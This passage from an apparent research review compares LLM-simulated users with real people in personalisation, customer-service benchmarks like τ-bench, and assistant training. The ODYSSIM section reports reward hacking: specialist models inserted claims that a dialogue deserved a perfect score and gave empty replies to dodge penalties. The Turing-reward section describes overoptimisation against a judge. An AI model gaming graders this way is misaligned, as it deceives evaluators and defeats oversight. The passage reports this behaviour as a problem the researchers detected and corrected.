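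The researchers also checked how each side's flattery predicted the other's in the next turn. When a real user was 1 point more flattering, the assistant's reply was about 0.15 points more flattering, and flattery from the assistant was followed by slightly more from the user. With GPT-4o as the user, the assistant's flattery was again followed by slightly more from the user, but the other association reversed, and a user who was 1 point more flattering got a reply about 0.08 points less flattering. The same reversal appeared when the user treated the assistant as a friend. These are associations, since nobody varied the flattery on purpose. But if they reflect cause and effect, a developer who used these simulated users to look for escalating flattery could see it decrease when it would have grown with real people.

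Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a widely used but "relatively naive" kind of simulator, a general model with a profile in its prompt. Newer methods train the simulator on real behaviour or give it far more detailed personas, and might do better. The experiment therefore shows how far to trust the usual approach, but not how well simulation could work at its best. Kirk and colleagues recommend that anyone still using the usual approach randomise the order of the options, start some conversations from current news and adjust the simulator to write more like real users.

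### Simulated editors are easier to learn from

PRISM-X compares finished assistants, whereas Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied the learning itself in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia article, and a user edited the summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. The system then tried to learn from the edits and write a better summary of the next article. One algorithm put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries into the prompt, another kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after each edit, and a baseline did not learn from the edits.

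When GPT-4o played the user, both algorithms beat the baseline after a single edited example, then stopped improving over the remaining articles. With 30 people, the algorithm that used examples showed no significant improvement between the first and last of ten articles. The algorithm that kept a list improved, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because everyone in the group had mostly cut sentences and rewritten little. They conclude that the algorithms gave real people no benefit, which contradicts the simulation.

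The simulated editors were easier to learn from because their edits were more extreme and more consistent. Their summaries for children used simpler language and averaged 157 tokens (word-pieces), while people's averaged 88. People often shortened a summary without rephrasing it. In these cases, the algorithm with the list recorded that the user had shortened the text significantly, but not the original or final length, so later summaries came out no shorter.

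In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, edited them and inferred the preferences behind the edits. The learner only had to recognise habits that the same model had produced, so the setup resembles a matched test, in which a scripted teacher and a learner share the same formula.

The human half of this study is weak, however. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 more for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30 people in three groups of 8 to 13. With groups this small, the lack of a significant improvement is poor evidence that the algorithm doesn't work. The last exclusion may also have removed people who were happy with the first summary, although Gröner and Chiou report that looser rules gave similar conclusions. The exclusions most affected the group whose algorithm kept a list, perhaps because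 that algorithm was slower, and more careful participants gave up. The simulation could not have revealed this problem because a simulated editor doesn't tire of waiting.

The participants were also writing for an assigned audience, not for themselves, so the study shows how differently GPT-4o and people carry out the same editing instructions, but not how well GPT-4o can imitate one person's taste.

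### Smaller gains with real people

Two personalisation methods have been tested on a larger scale with both simulated and real users. Both kept some of their advantage with real users, but much less than in simulation.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a small Llama model to read a few of a user's past choices and write answers to suit that user. All the training data came from simulated people. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic scores:

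r(answer) = w₁ × s₁(answer) + w₂ × s₂(answer) + …

The scores s are the same for everybody, and might reflect how concise or how formal an answer is. Only the weights w differ between people, so a new user answers only 10 to 20 questions. PReF picks these questions to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as fast as possible. The table shows how often each method's answers beat unpersonalised ones.

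| Method | Win rate with simulated users (%) | Win rate with real people (%) | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | 82.6 | 68.2 | 50 |
| PReF | 83 after 10 answers, 85 after 20 | 67 after 15 answers | 28 |

A method that made no difference would win 50% of the time. Both methods' gains over that baseline were about half as large with real people as in simulation. The 95% confidence interval for PReF with real people runs from 57% to 77%, so its true gain could be anything from about a fifth to three-quarters of the simulated one. The unpersonalised answers may also have differed somewhat between the simulated and human tests. The similar shrinkage in two studies is suggestive, but others could not use it to correct their own results.

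The design of the simulated users probably explains much of the shrinkage. Each of PReF's simulated users had two traits from a list of seven opposing pairs, such as preferring long or short answers. PReF learned its basic scores from these users, so the scores suited them better than people with other tastes.

Singh and colleagues deliberately made their simulated people consistent. If a persona did not settle which answer the person would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the persona to justify the choice. They also discarded any label that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Before GPT-4o refined the personas, the labels were about as unpredictable as a coin that lands heads 66% of the time, and afterwards as one that lands heads 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues argue that a learner needs this kind of structure in its training data, and their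 success with real people supports this. But the same consistency makes simulated people too easy a test, since the PRISM-X participants were much less consistent in their own choices.

Neither study shows whether a ranking of personalised methods on simulated users would hold for real people. Singh and colleagues compared FSPO with several rivals on simulated users, and Shenfeld and colleagues did the same for PReF. In the tests with real people, however, the only comparisons were with unpersonalised answers and, for FSPO, a simpler form of training.

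Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested three methods on both synthetic users and real people. Their own method, CLIPR, asks the user questions and turns the answers into rules, such as always serving drinks cold. GATE also asks questions but keeps the raw conversation, while CIPHER learns from corrections. In simulated kitchen tasks with synthetic users, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time, CIPHER 71% to 73% and GATE 64%. With 30 people and a similar set of tasks, CLIPR got 84%, GATE 70% and CIPHER 61%. CLIPR ranked first in both tests, but the order of GATE and CIPHER reversed.

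The switch may be due more to the tasks than to the people, because GATE also beat CIPHER on one of the other simulated datasets. The simulated users were unusually cooperative, though. Claude Opus 4.6 played them from a fixed profile and was told never to invent preferences outside it. Hyk and Saisubramanian say this setup tests whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person's.

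Simulated users can also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. Balepur and colleagues built a tool that infers researchers' interests from papers they choose and writes them personalised literature reports. It did well with synthetic users made from real authors' papers. The team then interviewed 21 researchers while they used it. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the tool applied something true of one paper to all of a person's work, or suggested a focus so narrow that the report would leave out too much.

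After identifying the problems, Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked. The models saw the same material as the users, along with a definition of each problem and six examples. None did significantly better than always guessing that the user was satisfied. The definitions and examples were not enough, though better prompts or special training might help.

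### What a person's own judgements add

If a written profile leaves out too much, a person's earlier decisions might supply what is missing. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgements about which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, with the option of choosing neither. The researchers then gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgements and asked it to predict new ones. Some versions also included a log of the annotator's clicks and reading times, or a transcript of the annotator explaining each decision while watching a replay of it.

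| What the model saw | Accuracy on harmlessness (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Past judgements | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Past judgements and activity log | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Past judgements and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |

These are averages over four models, and the last three rows also average over different numbers of examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Explanations helped most but take about five times as long to collect as the activity logs, which made the predictions worse. The best setting for harmlessness used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgements and reached 58.1%, 9.9 points above the same model with no examples. He and colleagues picked this setting from 64 using the same judgements on which they report its accuracy, so a test on new judgements would probably show a smaller gain.

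Some of the improvement could come from seeing examples of the task, whoever had made them. To check this, the researchers replaced the person's examples with ones from other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the person's own judgements carried some information about that person.

Averaged over the settings, though, the simulation did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most common answer. On pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, it predicted their answer correctly about 36% of the time, barely better than random guessing. An individual simulation would be most useful on these pairs, because a simulation of the typical rater is bound to get them wrong.

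The simulation worked worst for annotators who often disagreed with others and, on helpfulness, for those who often had no preference. Leaving out hard-to-simulate annotators would therefore make the simulated group more decisive and conventional than the real one. Annotators who were easy to simulate on one task were not reliably easy to simulate on the other, although only ten people did both. Survey researchers who build "digital twins" of their respondents from longer questionnaires also have to deal with some people being harder to simulate than others.

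He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs again later, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining error comes from the simulation and how much comes from annotators who would have changed their own answers.

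## Simulated users in conversations and tasks

The simulated users in PRISM-X talked to assistants and then ranked them. Researchers also use simulated users to test AI agents that carry out tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight.

### Older simulators for dialogue and search

Researchers simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues published an agenda-based simulator for training spoken dialogue systems. The simulated caller has a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant, and a stack of things still to say. At each turn it takes the next items off the top, and rules add new ones in response to the system, for example a correction if the system has misheard the price range. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) describes early simulators as easy to control and interpret but less varied in their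 language than real users.

Labhishetty and Zhai proposed tester-based evaluation for simulated users of search engines. The researcher first assembles systems whose order is already known, for example a search engine and a deliberately weakened copy. The simulator then uses each one, and passes if its results put them in the right order. This tests ranking transfer directly, whether or not the simulator resembles people in other ways. Bernard and Balog found in a 2024 study, cited by Meshi and colleagues, that a simulator that behaves more like people does not necessarily predict a system's performance better.

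### The simulated customer in τ-bench

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer from a written instruction. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard meets all the requirements, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent learns this only from the customer's messages. It can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's rules.

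When the conversation ends, a program gives the agent 1 point if the database is in exactly the right state and the agent has supplied any information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. A good agent can therefore fail because the simulated customer left out part of its instruction, such as the thermostat. The agent's job is easier if the customer gives the whole instruction in the first message.

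### 451 people as customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 tasks. The participants worked in three separate groups, each of which covered every task, and all of them dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

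The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. With four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or people, it succeeded less often than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

One task shows how a simulated customer can make the agent's job easier. A person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, the agent failed to find the account, and the person later could not identify the order. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15%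 of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%.

Some of the gap may arise because the participants were acting out someone else's wishes, and a participant who overlooks a condition in the instruction will fail the task. Real customers are less likely to forget what they want. But the researchers also used a language model to filter out conversations in which people had not played the role well enough, which probably removed some confused or careless customers. The success rate with real customers could therefore be higher or lower than 63.6%.

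### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of them describe behaviour and consist of simple counts, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite word. If the count is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, at 49.0% against 15.3%, would score 48, and its share of short messages, at 1.0% against 29.0%, would score 7. The fifth measure compares customers' ratings of the agent. For the sixth, called the expected calibration error, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people.

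The table gives the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index, and shows how well the groups of people matched each other.

| Measure | Examples of what it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, dashes | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail customers give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt, questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
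| Reaction | Angry words, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success | 100 minus the calibration error in points | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The index is a poor guide to which simulator best predicts an agent's success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of 31 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest index scores, 73.5, but its error was 17.2 points. The index also counts a simulator's use of dashes, which presumably has little effect on whether an agent can process a refund. The researchers recommend reporting the separate measures as well as the total.

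They also tried to fix the behaviour with better instructions. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so others may work better, but it shows that making a simulator more human in one respect can make it less human in others.

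### Ratings from simulated customers

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 then answered the same questions about the same conversations, and its ratings were generally much higher. Its average rating of how human-like the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length, and its average overall score was higher by 18%. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task.

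Because the generosity differed between questions, a pleasant but ineffective agent could rank above an effective but stiff one, depending on which answers the researcher uses.

τ-bench's automatic score is not a good substitute for the survey either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Participants may have missed errors in the database, and other researchers have found mistakes in the benchmark's own tasks and scoring. Even so, a success rate on τ-bench is not the percentage of customers who get what they want.

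### Errors by task difficulty and dialect

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, two developers who tested this same agent with different simulated customers could easily have believed that one of them had the better agent.

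For the comparison with people, the researchers had GPT-4o play both sides of each task five times. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer and in 39.0% of those it had completed three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately hard ones. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulation generally overestimates agents.

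Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with real people can only be the same or higher, so any error at this level must be an underestimate. Some tasks also score 0% by bad luck. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about one time in three. If the researchers ran the same simulator again, the success rate on these tasks would probably be above 0%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

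The overall results of the two studies agree in direction. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. This gap is smaller than the variation Seshadri and colleagues found when they slightly changed the simulated customer's prompt, by limiting its politeness or giving it a name and a city. With those changes, the success rate on the same tasks ranged from 46.7% to 55.6%.

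The American average also combines two groups of participants with very different results, white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group and the calibration error, which here is the average gap between simulated and human success over the six levels.

| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
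|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The way the researchers sorted the tasks inflates every group's calibration error, but it cannot explain why one group's error is larger, because every group was compared with the same simulated results.

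With speakers of Standard American English, the overall success rate was almost exactly the simulated 50%. The inflation in this study therefore comes from speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulated customer would have had a fair estimate of how often its agent works for some customers, but would not have known that it fails others more often. No single prompt fixed this. Limiting the simulator's politeness reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city brought it closer to Indian participants, but the Kenyan version moved it further from Kenyan participants.

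Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault in each. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from the customer, for example through a misunderstanding. An agent that checked its understanding more often might prevent some of these, but tests with simulated customers would understate the benefit.

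### Whether simulated users rank assistants correctly

Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with real people, so they cannot show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. An easy customer may help some agents more than others. For example, an agent that is good at drawing information out of people would lose its advantage with a customer who volunteers everything.

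Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used the assistants for help with maths problems or with writing a document. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the conversations.

When GPT-4o had only the task and relevant background, its simulated ratings had a Spearman correlation with the human ones of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user, including what the person understood or wanted and how they wrote, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For maths, the most useful part of the profile was how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the full profile worked best.

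These correlations are encouraging, but they depend on more than the order of the nine assistants. The researchers calculated them over 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of difficulty or one type of document. If hard problems lead to lower ratings whichever assistant helps, a simulator can get a good correlation partly by recognising hard problems. For documents, people rated all the assistants about equally except two small ones, so there was also little order to predict.

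The profiles may also have given the simulator an unfair advantage, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same human conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor left someone confused, the profile could record that the person struggled with the topic, and the simulated conversation might then go badly for the same reason. A researcher testing a new assistant has no human conversations with it to build profiles from. A stricter test would build each profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and use it to predict that person's rating of a different assistant.

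### Predicting what a person does next

Other studies measure how closely simulated users behave like real ones, rather than how well the assistant scores. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used records of 31,865 online shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions. Language models given only a prompt generated the shopper's actual action 11.86% of the time. A small model fine-tuned on real sessions, with invented reasoning added to explain each action, did so 17.26% of the time.

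These figures look poor, but even a close friend could not reliably predict someone's next click. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what is achievable. Its benchmark, *OmniBehavior*, contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and models have to predict things like whether a user will like a video or buy a product. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three people who could search the same records scored 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The models did worse than people, but a perfect score is not a realistic target.

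The models did much better with a person's own history. Replacing it with someone else's cut one model's score for yes-or-no actions from 0.26 to 0.12. Even with the right history, the simulated users were too active and too similar to each other. Real users took a given action, such as liking or buying, less than 10% of the time, and simulated users did so far more often. Chen and colleagues also divided how much one user's behaviour varied over time by how much users differed from each other. The ratio was about 0.29 for real people and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so a simulated person differed from other simulated people only slightly more than from themselves over time.

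The study also measured how much people's interests drift from one day to the next, using the share of topics that appear on only one of the two days. If someone looks at cooking, football and phones on Monday and at cooking and travel on Tuesday, three of the four topics appear on only one day, so the drift is 0.75. Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic ones 0.17. A test on people whose interests barely change would be too easy for a personalised assistant, because it could keep relying on old information.

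However, the synthetic users in this comparison came from LoCoMo, an older collection of artificial long-term conversations, not from the 11 models. Someone scrolling through videos may touch on many more passing topics than someone chatting, so the difference in activity could account for part of the gap.

### Comparing whole populations of users

A test on simulated users does not require each of them to match a particular person, as long as the group contains the right mixture of behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured this for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A language model extracted the user's goal from each, and every simulator held its own conversation with the same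 goal. The comparison then had three steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave feedback and supplied background.
2. A program sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical.

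| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

All the simulators differed much more from real users than real users differed from each other. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, commanding users, and it invented users who were full of greetings and thanks. Part of the difference may arise because the real users had talked to different assistants from the one in the simulations.

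Many of the simulators resembled each other more than any of them resembled people. As with simulated annotators, agreement between several simulators is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Mixing simulators can help when they behave differently, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b do in writing. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 behave similarly, and combining them made the match to people worse than using Gemma alone.

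These results also disagree sharply with the User-Sim Index. A small model called HumanLM-opinion was about as close to real coding users as Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it came last of the 31 simulators on the index, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was 27th. Some of the disagreement must come from the different measures, and some from the difference between asking for code and returning a purchase. A good realism score in one setting is weak evidence of realism in another.

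### Reacting to a bad assistant

Researchers usually want a simulator to test an assistant that nobody has used yet. A simulator that only repeats how people reacted to existing assistants could match old conversations perfectly and still be useless for this. Meshi and colleagues therefore built two assistants for clothes shopping, a good one and a deliberately bad one that misinterpreted keywords, strayed off topic and had a weakened search function. In 4,146 conversations, 897 people shopped with one or the other without knowing which, and afterwards reported how they had felt at each turn. The average frustration score was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

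The test is to build a simulator using only conversations with the good assistant and see how it reacts to the bad one. In a summary also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report results for three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it became too annoyed, and it stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The second saw three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. Both became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had.

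This resembles Labhishetty and Zhai's approach, since the researchers knew in advance which assistant was better. A simulated shopper equally happy with both could not have ranked them. The test is still fairly easy, because two versions of a preference learning method usually differ much less than an assistant designed to help and one designed to confuse. A harder test could use several assistants of gradually decreasing quality and check at what point the simulator can no longer tell them apart.

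### Telling simulated users from real ones

In a Turing-style test, a judge tries to pick out the simulated user. The judge can be a person, a language model or a classifier trained on human and simulated conversations. Meshi and Goldman trained such a classifier, and it identified nearly all the simulated conversations, including those from the fine-tuned simulator that had reacted properly to the bad assistant. Flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking made them recognizable. A simulator that fails this test may still be useful for ranking assistants, since the ranking may not depend on users' grammar.

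Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use the test to train a simulator. A judge model reads a user's earlier messages and then two replies, the real one and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The simulator's reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The reward does not increase for scores above 5. Without this limit, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, which is a form of overoptimisation.

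The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply. The table shows how often they picked the simulated one instead. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

| Training | Chat (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 49 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for similar content | 50 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing rewards | 57 | 50 |

The 57%, which Wang and colleagues take as a success, is a slight miss for a simulator because people found the simulated replies more convincing than the real ones. The model may have learned what people expect a chatbot user to sound like. Fine-tuning alone reached 49% in chat, so the clearest gain from Turing rewards among human judges is on Reddit, where rewards for similar content did just as well. People also saw only one reply at a time, written in response to a real conversation, so a simulator that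 passes this test could still drift from human behaviour over ten turns of its own.

### Why a good assistant can be a poor user

Developers train assistants to be clear, complete and agreeable. Real users are often none of these, and it is hard to make a model drop these habits by prompting it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's messages were so long and carefully hedged that it still sounded like an assistant. On the User-Sim Index, the small GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored only 59.2.

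However, greater capability does not by itself make a model worse at simulating users. In the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than its two smaller versions. Assistant training seems to be at least part of the problem. In a preliminary experiment on writing, one small Qwen model was closer to real users before assistant training than after.

In *ODYSSIM*, a follow-up by much of the team behind the τ-bench study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the start to simulate users. They first trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 21.4 million interactions gathered from 62 public datasets, including conversations, role-play and psychology experiments. They then used reinforcement learning to produce a specialist for each of 23 tests of human simulation, and trained the model on the specialists' best answers. It averaged 64.6 on the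 tests, close to the 65.5 of the far larger Claude Opus 4.7, and was best or joint best on eight. Some of this success is specific to the tests, because the model trained on material from many of them and language models of the same kind graded both the training and the results.

The specialists also learned to cheat. In a test of social skills, one added remarks to the dialogue claiming that the relationship deserved a perfect score. In another test, where the judge subtracted points for mistakes, the model learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine" that contained nothing to penalize. The researchers had to add a cheating detector and change the scoring.

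τ-bench is a fairer trial, since customer service was not part of the training. The new model scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent, compared with 87.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 93.5 for people. This measure counts angry words and changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, however, so it cannot show whether the model gets angry at the right moments, as the ConvApparel test can. On the overall index, the model came slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.1, which did better on the survey ratings and on the agent's success rate. Those are the two measures that matter most to someone using a simulator to evaluate an agent. The gains in human-like conversation did not carry over to them, though they might still make the simulator better for training assistants.

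## Training an assistant on simulated users, then testing it on people

An error in a simulated user does more damage in training than in evaluation. Suppose a simulated user rates answers that end with a question 10 points too high, and an assistant ends one answer in twenty that way. In an evaluation, the error raises the assistant's average score by half a point. If a developer trains the assistant on the same ratings, it may learn to end every answer with a question, which would raise its average score by 10 points in error. This is a form of overoptimisation, which AlpacaFarm also produced with simulated labels.

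When simulated users are predictable, an assistant trained on them can become very good at a narrow range of conversations without getting better at conversations with real people.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues varied only the simulated user, to measure how much that choice matters. Every assistant started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and every simulated user was a version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The simulated users' goals came from real conversations in WildChat.

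- **Plain role-play:** the model wrote all the user's messages, with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.
- **Role-play with real openings:** the first message came from the real WildChat user, and the model wrote the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** this version also used real openings, and gave the user a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
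- **Fine-tuned:** this version used real openings too, but the researchers had trained the model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

After each simulated conversation, two judge models scored the assistant's helpfulness, and their scores served as the reward. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online. Each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

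| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-play, against the starting assistant | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against trained on plain role-play | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training on plain role-play raised the assistant's score with its own simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the starting one. Participants often found its writing thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at following the conversation, though they sometimes found its replies too long.

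### Personas, larger simulators and no simulator

Only three of the assistants were tested with real people. Suh and colleagues tested the others on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models, different from those used in training, check it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's.

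| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Win rate against the starting assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting assistant) | 51.1 | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Role-play with personas, 32 billion parameters | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 61.5 | 68.4 |
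| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 64.8 | 75.0 |

The human study compared a fine-tuned simulator with plain role-play, but only the fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages. The table shows a 7.9-point gap on WildBench between the assistants trained on the two simulators, and real openings alone account for 3.0 of those points. Some of the 57.3% win rate with people may therefore come from the openings, which any developer with a log of real requests could add to a role-playing simulator.

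Adding personas brought only a small further gain. A larger role-playing model brought no statistically significant gain, although it also came from a newer generation, Qwen3. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages.

They also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the same two judges scored them. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, about as many as the one trained on the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator, and it beat the assistants trained on the three original role-playing simulators. It had an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to real conversations. Even so, a developer with a log of real conversations should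 check that training with a simulator works better than training on the log.

WildBench also favours the fine-tuned simulator, because both come from WildChat. The trained assistant's advantage over the starting assistant was 18 points above an even split on the benchmark, but only 8 with people, who had no connection to WildChat.

On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not statistically significant in maths or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, so the choice of simulator may matter less for questions with one right answer than that study's results suggest.

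### Testing an assistant on other simulators

Before paying any participants, a developer can check for overfitting to a simulator by testing the assistant on simulators it did not train with. Suh and colleagues did this for every combination. The table shows some of the average scores from the two training judges, on a scale of 0 to 100. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer chatbots.

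| Simulator used in the test | Starting assistant | Trained on plain role-play | Trained on personas | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

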